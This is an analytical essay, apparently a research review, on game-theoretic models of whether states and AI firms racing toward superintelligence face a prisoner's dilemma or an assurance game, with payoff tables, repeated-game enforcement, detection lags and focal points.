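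The threshold is low largely because of the value chosen for S. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst outcome, yet their table puts it only one point below a race. If S were −50 and nothing else changed, a state would have to be more than 86% sure of its rival's restraint. The low threshold therefore depends on states seeing a race as almost as bad as losing one.

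A state that puts survival first might demand a lot from a treaty. In one example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore decides to build. By the same arithmetic, a treaty that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would make holding back the safer choice, but one that cut it to 15% would not.

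Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want enforcement as well as verification. They think enforcement would have to be very strong, and perhaps respond even to small violations, but they admit that few concrete proposals exist beyond severe economic sanctions. Such penalties are a precaution in case cheating is more attractive than the paper's final table suggests. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly looks to shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to make each side confident of the other's restraint without trust. Martin and Kelly argue in a second essay, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that inspectors and independent auditors can verify.

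### Governments that see only the prize

This argument depends on governments seeing the danger. Katzke and Futerman treat awareness as part of the case for racing, since a state that had never thought about superintelligence would not race to build it. But a government can understand what superintelligence would do for its army and still dismiss the idea of losing control of it. T remains high for that government, so the argument gives it no reason for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this condition in their claim, calling cooperation realistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks.

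There are signs that they are starting to. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. ABC News's *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* reported the same week that each country saw the other as the problem. A government that thinks the danger lies mainly in the other's AI may fear a catastrophe and still see little harm in going ahead itself. This belief underlies Tan's saviour premium, and it raises T as well as P.

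Opponents of a treaty deny that both sides prefer restraint. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts hold the United States to its word. They add that China wants arms control because it is behind in several critical areas. A state that intends to cheat has T above R, but a state that is losing a race may sincerely prefer to stop it. Dodge and Hochberg support the charge of cheating with German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control. These precedents, like China's record on trade, involve no risk that the cheat would lose control of what it was building.

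### Beyond superintelligence

The case for an assurance game is strongest where the forbidden act could lead directly to superintelligence. Among the proposed red lines, this is true of the ban on autonomous improvement, but not of a ban on chatbots that pass themselves off as human. No rival would bomb a data centre over such a chatbot, and the company responsible might make money from it and would not expect to lose control of the world. *The Manhattan Trap* does not show that R is above T in such a case.

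Katzke and Futerman draw a similar boundary for a different reason. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also tend to expose military secrets. The problem is worst when a banned technology looks like a permitted one and is used throughout the economy, as most AI is. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect arms control for AI in general to fail, but think a ban on superintelligence could succeed because such a project would stand out. Military drones, automated cyberwarfare and systems that can design new bioweapons would need separate agreements. A state's reasons for keeping each agreement would depend on what it could gain by breaking it, so the dangers of a race to superintelligence are not enough to show that states would have reason to comply.

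## How the size of the danger decides which game is played

Both views could be right about the same pair of countries at different levels of danger. In Tan's example, a prisoner's dilemma became an assurance game once a catastrophe was severe enough. Three models from 2025 and 2026 calculate where this switch happens. In all three, a large enough danger ends the prisoner's dilemma, but their results differ on how large it has to be and on whether danger alone can make a state hold back while its rival races.

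### The crossover probability

The simplest model comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which appeared on the online forum LessWrong. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and each gets 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability q that it loses control, which costs both sides D. Otherwise the builder gains W at the other side's expense, so the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system matters. The payoffs are

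T = (1 − q)W − qD

R = 0

P = −qD

S = −(1 − q)W − qD

R is above P, and P is above S, so the game depends on whether T is above 0. It is when

q < W/(W + D)

Below that probability the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above it they are in an assurance game. If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good, the crossover is at 50%, which is roughly the figure Hunter Ash had in mind. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad, it falls to 10%, and if 99 times as bad, to 1%. With W = 10 and D = 90, the payoffs on either side of the crossover are as follows:

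| Chance of losing control | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Assurance game |

The essay argues that the heads of leading AI companies already face an assurance game by their own estimates, since Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. But the probability at which the race becomes an assurance game also depends on how they weigh a catastrophe against a victory. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that getting superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who values winning that highly might hold back only if the probability of disaster were much higher.

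The cost of losing the race does not appear in the formula, so a state's fear of losing can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. It does affect how sure the state must be that its rival will comply. In the second row of the table, a state does better to comply if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to comply. If losing cost 30 instead of 10, that threshold would be 62%. The threshold is also very high when the danger is just past the crossover, as it is when a penalty is only just large enough. At a danger of 11%, a state would have to be 90% sure that its rival will comply, even if losing still cost 10.

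### Weighing a head start against a shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents the RAND model that Tan contrasts with a race already under way. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

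Here complying means keeping to the baseline pace, so

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

R = 0.5A + 0.5B

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T gives (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first term is the value of a head start, which is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If a head start is worth more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worth less, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the payoffs of an assurance game.

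Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. The head start is worth 0.2 × 8, or 1.6.

| Shared cost c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 1.4 | Assurance game |

Other factors besides the danger can move a country from one row to the other. If the cost stays at 1 but second place becomes worth 6, the head start is worth only 0.8 and the game is an assurance game. The same happens if second place stays at 2 but the slower country's chance of coming first rises to 40%. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may be more focused on building frontier models and China on putting them to use. A country that can profit from AI it did not invent has a high B, so less fear of catastrophe is enough to make it prefer restraint.

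Subtracting S from P gives (0.5 − x)(A − B), which does not depend on c, so a country whose rival accelerates gains 1.6 by accelerating too, however large the danger. Tan concludes from this same cancellation effect that even "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, will fail to deter racing, because the winner still takes everything.

That conclusion is too strong if the countries are uncertain about each other's next move. In the RAND example, a country does better to comply when its confidence that its rival will comply is above 1.6/c, which is 53% when the cost c is 3 and 20% when it is 8. A warning shot that raised both countries' estimates of c would therefore make them more willing to comply despite doubts about each other.

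### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, led from KU Leuven) adds a difference in strength between the two states. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to put safety first. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control. This figure is a judgement informed by surveys of AI researchers, many of whom put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10% or more. C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W is now the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all).

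Racing improves a state's odds by an amount that depends on σ (sigma), the uncertainty in the contest. Let s be the safety level of a racing state, here 0.85, let b be (1 − s)/σ, and let v be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^−b) × v − 1

If its rival races, it does best to pause only when

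C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^b − 1) × v − 1

For two equally strong states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.76 and 2.16. In this case, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 68%. The payoffs at three levels of C show what the thresholds do:

| Cost of losing control C | T | R | P | S | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Preemption |
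| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | Trust |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0.02 | Safe Harmony |

In Preemption, both states race, and if they are equally strong, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust is the assurance game, and Safe Harmony is the harmony game. The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead.

Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the RAND model, where both countries suffer the full harm c if either accelerates. In the KU Leuven model, a state that pauses against a racing rival still has a 32% chance of finishing first, in which case the result is safe. Pausing alone therefore cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 10%. If the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth more than the better odds of winning that racing offers.

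A threshold of 0.76 seems very low compared with the LessWrong model's. At a 15% danger, the LessWrong model produces an assurance game only if a catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. Most of the difference comes from what happens when both sides hold back. In the LessWrong model, nobody gets superintelligence, so a lone violator goes from nothing to a chance at the whole prize. In the KU Leuven model, two states that pause are still in a contest that one of them will win safely, so a violator only improves its odds. The RAND model is similar to the KU Leuven model because one country always develops AGI. Like the race that Armstrong and colleagues model, both are better guides to rules on building AI carefully than to an outright ban. The LessWrong model's higher threshold is the relevant one for a ban.

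The thresholds also depend heavily on σ. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, equally strong states race when C is below 1.59, and neither will pause against a racing rival unless C is at least 8.86. In the model's equations one of the two states always wins, so σ works more like luck than like uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, which is how Roussel and colleagues describe it. A state gains more by speeding up when luck plays a smaller role.

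### When only the laggard races

Suppose that one state is far enough ahead to have an 80% chance of winning if both make the same choice. With the other settings as before and C at 1, the leader and the laggard have quite different reasons to race against a rival that pauses:

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both pause | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of winning if it races alone | 89% | 35% |
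| Chance that its racing causes a catastrophe | 13% | 5% |
| Payoff from pausing | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Payoff from racing | 0.63 | 0.24 |

The leader has little to gain by racing, because it would probably win anyway and racing would put a likely safe victory at risk. The laggard gains more ground by cutting corners, and it adds less danger because it will probably lose, and in this model a losing state's carelessness does no harm. In this situation, called Subversion, the leader keeps pausing even when the laggard races, because it gets 0.60 by pausing and 0.53 by racing.

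With these odds, Subversion covers every value of C from about 0.27 to 1.81. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause. There is no range in which the outcome depends on trust. Reassuring the laggard that the leader will comply doesn't help, because the laggard races anyway. Its payoffs have to change, and one way to change them is to make second place less bad. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the laggard stops racing once C reaches 0.97. This supports Salib's argument that a deal must offer China more than permanent second place.

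*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that people behave like this. The experiment paired participants in a race in which each repeatedly chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it added to that player's risk of a setback at the end. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose it more often, and those who were ahead less often. The most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent having chosen Unsafe on their last move.

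The researchers mainly wanted to test whether greater risk makes people more careful. They found no significant difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%, which fits poorly with models in which players switch strategy once the danger passes a threshold. But the setback in the experiment affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the result provides little evidence about how people respond to a shared disaster. The link between race position and unsafe choices came from an exploratory analysis and was statistically significant in only some versions of it.

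### If the loser's system is dangerous too

The LessWrong and KU Leuven models both assume that the race ends when someone wins and that only the winner's system can then cause a catastrophe. The discussion under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* considers the case without this assumption, where a second builder adds to the danger instead of only competing to be its source. A state then has a reason to hold back even when its rival doesn't.

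For example, suppose that D is still nine times W, and that the loser still finishes its own system if the winner's is safe. The loser's system has the same independent chance q of escaping control, and if it escapes, it always causes the same catastrophe. A state that joins a race now adds q(1 − q)D to the expected loss. The assurance game still begins at a danger of 10%, but above about 11% it becomes a harmony game. If the winner can prevent the loser's runaway system from causing a catastrophe half the time, the assurance game extends to about 22%, so the parties need to trust each other over a wider range of dangers when the winner can better protect the world from later systems.

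This calculation applies to a permanent ban. With a temporary pause, a dangerous loser can make an agreement less valuable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leader and a follower in a scenario where racing at full speed has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 24-month pause by both countries cuts this to 7% if the danger ends when the first country completes its development, but only to 79% if the follower goes on to complete its own. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader in this scenario, so its system is still dangerous when it is finished. Both figures depend on assumed inputs, but the gap between them is a reason for a pause agreement to require safety work from the follower too.

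A second racer might also add more danger than the first, for example because two hurried programmes provoke each other. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that could alter their game. Gan assumes something like it in a separate payoff example, where the chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Gan values strategic control at 4 and everything else about survival at 1, which produces a prisoner's dilemma, and says that no evidence guides either number. Putting higher values on survival into the same formulas gives the following:

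| Value of survival | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | Chicken |
| 10 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 7.8 | Harmony game |

In a game of chicken, each country wants to cross the red line if the other complies and to comply if the other crosses. Assurance backfires here, because a country that is certain its rival will comply has an incentive to cross. With these numbers, no value placed on survival produces an assurance game. An assurance game requires the first violation to bring enough of the danger to deter a country from crossing alone, and the second to add too little to deter a country whose rival has already crossed. That is plausible for a single runaway superintelligence, but less so for dangers that grow with each additional racer.

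### Many developers, and different fears

All three models have two players, but several companies are trying to build the most advanced AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing labs that each count only their own share of the harm their speed could do. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

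In the RAND example, a shared cost of 3 was enough to make restraint stable between two countries. If three developers can accelerate instead, each adding 1 to a total cost of 3, and a head start is still worth 1.6, then each gains by accelerating. They face a prisoner's dilemma even though the total danger is the same. Companies that agree about the overall danger may therefore still need a binding rule, because the danger each one adds can be too small to outweigh the value of a head start.

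The parties may disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list differing perceptions as a limitation. An earlier race model, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), lets players disagree about how much it costs to make AI safe, while each knows exactly what the others believe. Knowing a rival's beliefs doesn't necessarily prevent a race. Suppose one country in the RAND example puts the shared cost at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried country will accelerate whatever the other does. The more worried country knows this, and by its own estimates it gets 3 if it accelerates too and 1.4 if it doesn't. Both therefore race, although the more worried country would have kept a pact with a rival that shared its estimate.

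Each model therefore depends on the danger that decision-makers perceive. The KU Leuven group stresses this in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay for general readers, and argues that perceived danger is rising. It cites a 2023 open letter that gathered more than 30,000 signatures for a pause in AI development, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are indirect measures of what a government would risk in a race. The government actions it cites also date from 2023 and 2024, whereas the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which Abraham and colleagues cite, stresses national leadership in AI. The KU Leuven group itself concludes from investment levels and competitive rhetoric that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the risks.

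If that is right, evidence about the danger could partly substitute for a penalty, since a government that comes to expect a larger loss has less to gain by crossing the line alone. But both governments have to be convinced. If only one is, it may still have reason to race, even though it fears the race more than before.

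## Restraint when rivals can watch and respond

In most of the models so far, each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Real developers and governments choose repeatedly and watch each other, so a party can comply with a red line until its rival crosses it. If each side can see a crossing and respond to it, both may keep to the red line even though any single round is a prisoner's dilemma.

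### The grim trigger

The simplest strategy of this kind is the grim trigger. A player complies until anyone crosses, and from then on it crosses in every round. Let δ (delta), between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low if the player is impatient or thinks there may be no next round. Against a rival that uses the grim trigger, complying for ever is worth R in every round, or R/(1 − δ) in total. Crossing brings T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

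δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, δ must be at least one half. If δ is 0.8 and each player picks either the grim trigger or constant crossing, a player's totals are as follows:

| | The other uses the grim trigger | The other always crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses the grim trigger** | 15 (R) | 9 (S) |
| **Player always crosses** | 12 (T) | 10 (P) |

The repeated game is an assurance game, although each round is a prisoner's dilemma. A player does better with the grim trigger than with constant crossing if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to use the grim trigger too. Constant crossing by both players is still an equilibrium. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment that pairs people with AI players, notes that this is true of every repeated prisoner's dilemma.

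The argument needs an open-ended future. If both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished later for crossing the line in it. Both will therefore cross in the last round whatever happened earlier, so the threat of doing so can't deter crossing in the round before, and so on back to the first round. In practice, people cooperate more than this reasoning predicts. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) had people play prisoner's dilemmas lasting 60 seconds. When players could switch at any instant, the median rate of mutual cooperation was usually about 90%. When the 60 seconds were split into eight rounds, it was less than half as high, and in one-shot games it was close to zero. Cooperation rose steadily as the rounds got shorter, which suggests that how quickly players can respond matters a great deal.

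Mutual restraint can also be better for both players over a whole game even when it is worse in a single round. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, two players who both choose Unsafe earn 2 each in a round, and two who both choose Safe earn 1, so a single round is a deadlock game. But the risk of a setback builds up over the race, so two players who always choose Safe expect 59 each, while two who always choose Unsafe expect about 27 when the maximum risk is 60%.

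### A race that can end at any moment

A race to AGI may end before a country can respond to its rival. Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model to a game in which AGI arrives with a fixed probability in each round. If AGI arrives, the game ends with the one-shot payoffs; otherwise, the countries collect interim returns from the AI they have so far and choose again.

Let δ now be the probability that the race continues for another round, c the shared cost of acceleration, and h the value of a head start. Leaving interim returns aside, the grim trigger sustains the baseline pace when

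c > (1 − δ)h

A country that accelerates alone keeps its head start for only one round and benefits only if AGI arrives in that round. After that, its rival accelerates too, and both suffer a loss when AGI comes. In the earlier RAND example, a head start was worth 1.6 and the loss was 1, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the game is repeated, the same two countries can sustain restraint if the chance of AGI arriving within one round is below 62.5%. A round is the time a rival needs to notice and respond, so slow detection weakens the threat of retaliation by giving AGI more time to arrive first.

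Interim returns can favour either restraint or haste. They favour restraint if two cautious countries earn more while they wait than two hasty ones. When AGI is far off, these returns outweigh the other factors. Abraham and colleagues don't say which direction is more likely. In the experiment above, haste brought higher returns in every round.

The paper acknowledges that the chance of AGI might rise as knowledge accumulates. Suppose both countries know that it will pass 62.5% on a certain date. From then on they will race regardless of what happened before, so the threat of a race cannot deter cheating in the round just before that date. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so without interim returns to sustain it, the agreement fails from the start. If the countries are unsure when the date will come, the threat still has some deterrent effect.

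Some laboratory evidence suggests that an uncertain ending reduces cooperation in short games. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues compared games that ended at a fixed time with games that ended at random. In long games, both players cooperated about 61% of the time under either rule. In short games, they did so 56% of the time with a fixed ending and 45% with a random one.

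The threat also depends on how far apart the rivals are. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a draft model of a pact in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a laggard stays out of the race. Either side can respond to a breach by racing, and this grim trigger holds the pact together. In one of the paper's examples, it works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to keep sharing. Regular payments to keep the laggard out of the race can fail for a similar reason, because the leader will stop paying once it is far enough ahead. Even in the pact that works, the leader keeps its final discovery to itself, since nobody can respond after that.

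### Two firms that choose their speed

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment, and its rival sees the resulting progress at once. Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and the risk may grow with how far ahead of safety it is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms ignore any wider harm, so they are less cautious than firms that cared about the public would be.

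A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, firms that advance together both gain, at a net rate of α − β. They can race forever, or they can "pace". In pacing, two firms whose capabilities match each other and the level of safety both advance at speed g and run no risk.

The risk of disaster changes as racing firms get further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with one number, the effective hazard. For a race that starts with the firms level with safety, this is the constant rate of disaster that would make the race worth as much to them as it is under the actual, changing risk.

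If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing is better for both when the effective hazard is greater than that. A firm that slows alone gives up more. It loses (1 − g)α because its own capability grows more slowly, and it gets nothing back because its rival's capability grows as fast as before. Slowing down against a rival that never will therefore pays only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

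| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium outcomes | Nearest one-shot game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only | Deadlock |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Assurance game |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing survives, racing does not | Harmony game |

The middle band is the range of dangers over which the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Its width is (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress hurts a firm more.

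The prisoner's dilemma is missing from the table because each firm can respond to the other immediately. Suppose the risk is a steady 0.9 whenever a firm is ahead of safety, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, as in one of the paper's examples. If each firm had to choose racing or pacing at the start and could never change, the payoffs per unit of current profit would be T = 0.417, R = 0.400, P = 0.345 and S = 0.256, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When firms can adjust, a firm that starts to race never gets the 0.417, because its rival races too. It gets 0.345, which is less than the 0.400 it would get if both paced.

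Even so, one firm can't establish pacing by slowing down alone. In the paper's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, one firm is level with safety and the other is slightly behind. The leader earns 0.3448 if it races. If it slows to the speed of safety until its rival catches up, and the rival races throughout, the leader earns 0.3396, because it gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. By the model's formulas, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370 if the rival also began pacing after catching up. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do later.

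Some of these results depend on the exponential profit formula, but the case for pacing does not. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for a much wider class of profit functions, a grim trigger sustains pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing at every point along the way, provided the risk is low enough to make the threat of racing credible.

Faster safety progress makes pacing more likely, because firms have less to gain by running ahead of it. With the steady risk of 0.9, racing stops being an equilibrium once g is above 0.55, so safety research can partly substitute for a treaty. But if the risk starts at zero and climbs slowly enough as firms pull ahead of safety, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as racing firms do.

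Pacing also has to start early, because firms already ahead of safety would have to stand still until it caught up, while the systems they had built went on generating risk. In the steady-risk example, two equally capable firms would rather keep racing if they were more than about 0.06 units of capability ahead of safety, an amount that raises a firm's own profit by only 13%. Firms may also settle on something less safe than pacing, since both can earn more by taking turns pushing ahead of safety if they are patient enough.

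### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often have more capable models in-house than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, during which a firm's new capability brings it no profit and its rival cannot see it. Below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing, however short the lag is. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it however long the lag is, and between the two they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. A firm that races in secret builds a lead before its rival finds out. Both firms then move at top speed, so the rival can never catch up.

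In the steady-risk example, pacing is worth 0.400, and secret racing is worth the following:

| Lag before the rival can see (in the model's units of time) | Payoff from racing in secret |
|---|---|
| None | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |
| The rival never finds out | 0.417 |

Pacing is stable up to a detection lag of about 0.61. As the lag grows, the payoff from cheating rises from the value of a mutual race to the full temptation payoff of the prisoner's dilemma. Two firms with the same profits and fear of disaster can therefore be in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how soon they would catch each other cheating.

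Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by placing outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, inside companies. Their model probably understates the need for these evaluators, because it treats an internal AI system as harmless until its release. A system that improves itself could escape control before its developer releases it.

A delay in observing rivals can hide their restraint as well as their cheating. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop developing but can't restart, and that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. If the news is slow enough, racing for ever becomes self-enforcing and leads to certain disaster, because a firm that stops falls behind while its rival goes on raising the risk for both. Faster news doesn't always help, since each firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When firms are only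 moderately sure that their rivals are rational, a small increase in transparency can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, though a large increase can restore it.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows that patient players can sustain cooperation even when they learn of each other's moves late. But payoffs in a standard repeated game are the same in every round, whereas a rival running a secret AI project uses the delay to build a lead, which changes later payoffs.

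Between states, the time available to respond may shrink even while both comply. In Gan's simulation of a joint pause, the leader has to discover the follower's secret programme and restart its own before the follower catches up. If the follower starts the secret programme on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the follower needs only 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 if it starts after two. Detection that takes ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, although neither country's AI has advanced. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months even if it started on the first day.

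Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter a breakout. With the payoffs in Gan's example (T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1), a 32% chance of discovering one in time is enough. But keeping up that chance takes more monitoring as the window shrinks, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the pact. This date depends on assumed costs and payoffs. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pact could not begin.

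### A rival's reaction and an authority's penalty

The penalties discussed earlier came from an authority, such as a treaty body that fines violators. In these models, the only penalty for crossing a red line is that the rival stops holding back. A rival that sees the crossing has its own reason to cross too, so nobody has to prove a violation to a court or collect a fine from a powerful state.

When the penalty for a violation is that the rival starts racing too, it is easy to set up but harmful to use, because the race puts both sides in more danger, including the one that kept its word. An authority can fit a fine to the offence and correct a mistaken verdict, but under a grim trigger a single false alarm starts a permanent race. The violator also keeps whatever lead it has already gained. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers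 agreements built on controls inside AI chips, therefore judges their stability largely by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race.

A rival's response can deter only if the rival would actually carry it out. When Gan replaces the example's modest risks with the full scenario's 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. The follower can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from breaking out. The threat becomes credible after about six months of joint safety research, because the research makes a race less deadly. An authority's fine doesn't have this problem, since imposing it doesn't raise the risk of catastrophe.

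### When there is no next round

Speed suits this kind of enforcement because a developer can go a little faster, its rival can match it, and both can slow down again. But a red line may forbid a single act that nobody can undo. If a self-improving system escapes control the first time a developer runs it, the rival's reaction comes too late to matter. This is the case where δ is 0 in the RAND condition, which then becomes the one-shot cutoff, c > h. The prospect of a reply no longer helps, and the size of the danger again determines which game the parties are in.

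Most such acts, however, take preparation. A developer has to assemble chips and train a model before it can let the model improve itself, and a rival that sees those steps can respond before the self-improvement begins. This is a reason to set the agreed limit well short of the forbidden act, for example on computing power or the pace of training, so that rivals have time to respond to a breach. How much time they need depends on the monitoring. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that if verification were almost immediate, any decisive action would have to take perhaps only hours.

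Other red lines forbid things a developer might do every day, such as letting a chatbot pass as a person. A rival has plenty of chances to respond to these violations, but its response has to hurt the violator to deter it. A developer that speeds up in response to a rival speeding up takes away that rival's lead. A developer that responds to a deceptive chatbot by releasing its own may win back a few customers, but the users of both products bear most of the harm.

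## Whether common knowledge and focal points are enough

In an assurance game, mutual restraint and mutual crossing are both equilibria. Governments that declare a red line hope to make everyone expect restraint. A declaration is easy to make and needs no inspectors, so the assurance argument would be much stronger if a declaration were enough to secure restraint.

### A line that stands out

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in 1960. In one of his puzzles, people had planned to meet in New York but forgotten to say where. Farrell and Rabin recount in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that the most common answer at the time was Grand Central Station. People chose it because they expected others to think of it too, so it didn't have to be a convenient place to meet.

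A complete ban stands out in a similar way, as in Schelling's example of poison gas in warfare. "No gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" leaves each side guessing how much, where and against whom. Two AI developers who both want to be careful may likewise disagree about how many safety tests are enough. If one runs fewer tests than the other thinks necessary, the other can't tell whether its rival is cheating or simply thought fewer were enough. A ban avoids this problem only if its wording leaves no question of degree. The Beijing scientists' rule does leave one, because it covers systems that "substantially increase" the ability to design weapons, and developers could disagree about how large an increase is substantial.

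Experiments suggest that a public proposal can create a focal point even when nobody has to follow it. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes a study of players who could not talk to each other. When the experimenters publicly suggested one of three equally good outcomes, players coordinated 98% of the time, compared with 40% without a suggestion. When the suggested outcome was unfair to one player, they coordinated only 16% of the time. A red line that locked in one country's lead might fail for the same reason.

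In those games, aiming for the best outcome was not risky. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of coordination experiments, reports a later study that used a stag hunt. The risky choice paid 8 if the partner also made it and 1 if not, while the safe choice always paid 5. Players who heard the experimenter recommend the risky choice coordinated on it.

### How sure a party has to be

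The confidence thresholds in the earlier examples all come from one formula. By complying instead of crossing, a party gains R − T if its rival complies and loses P − S if its rival crosses. With p again as its estimate of the chance that its rival will comply, complying is better when p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S), which means that

p > (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S))

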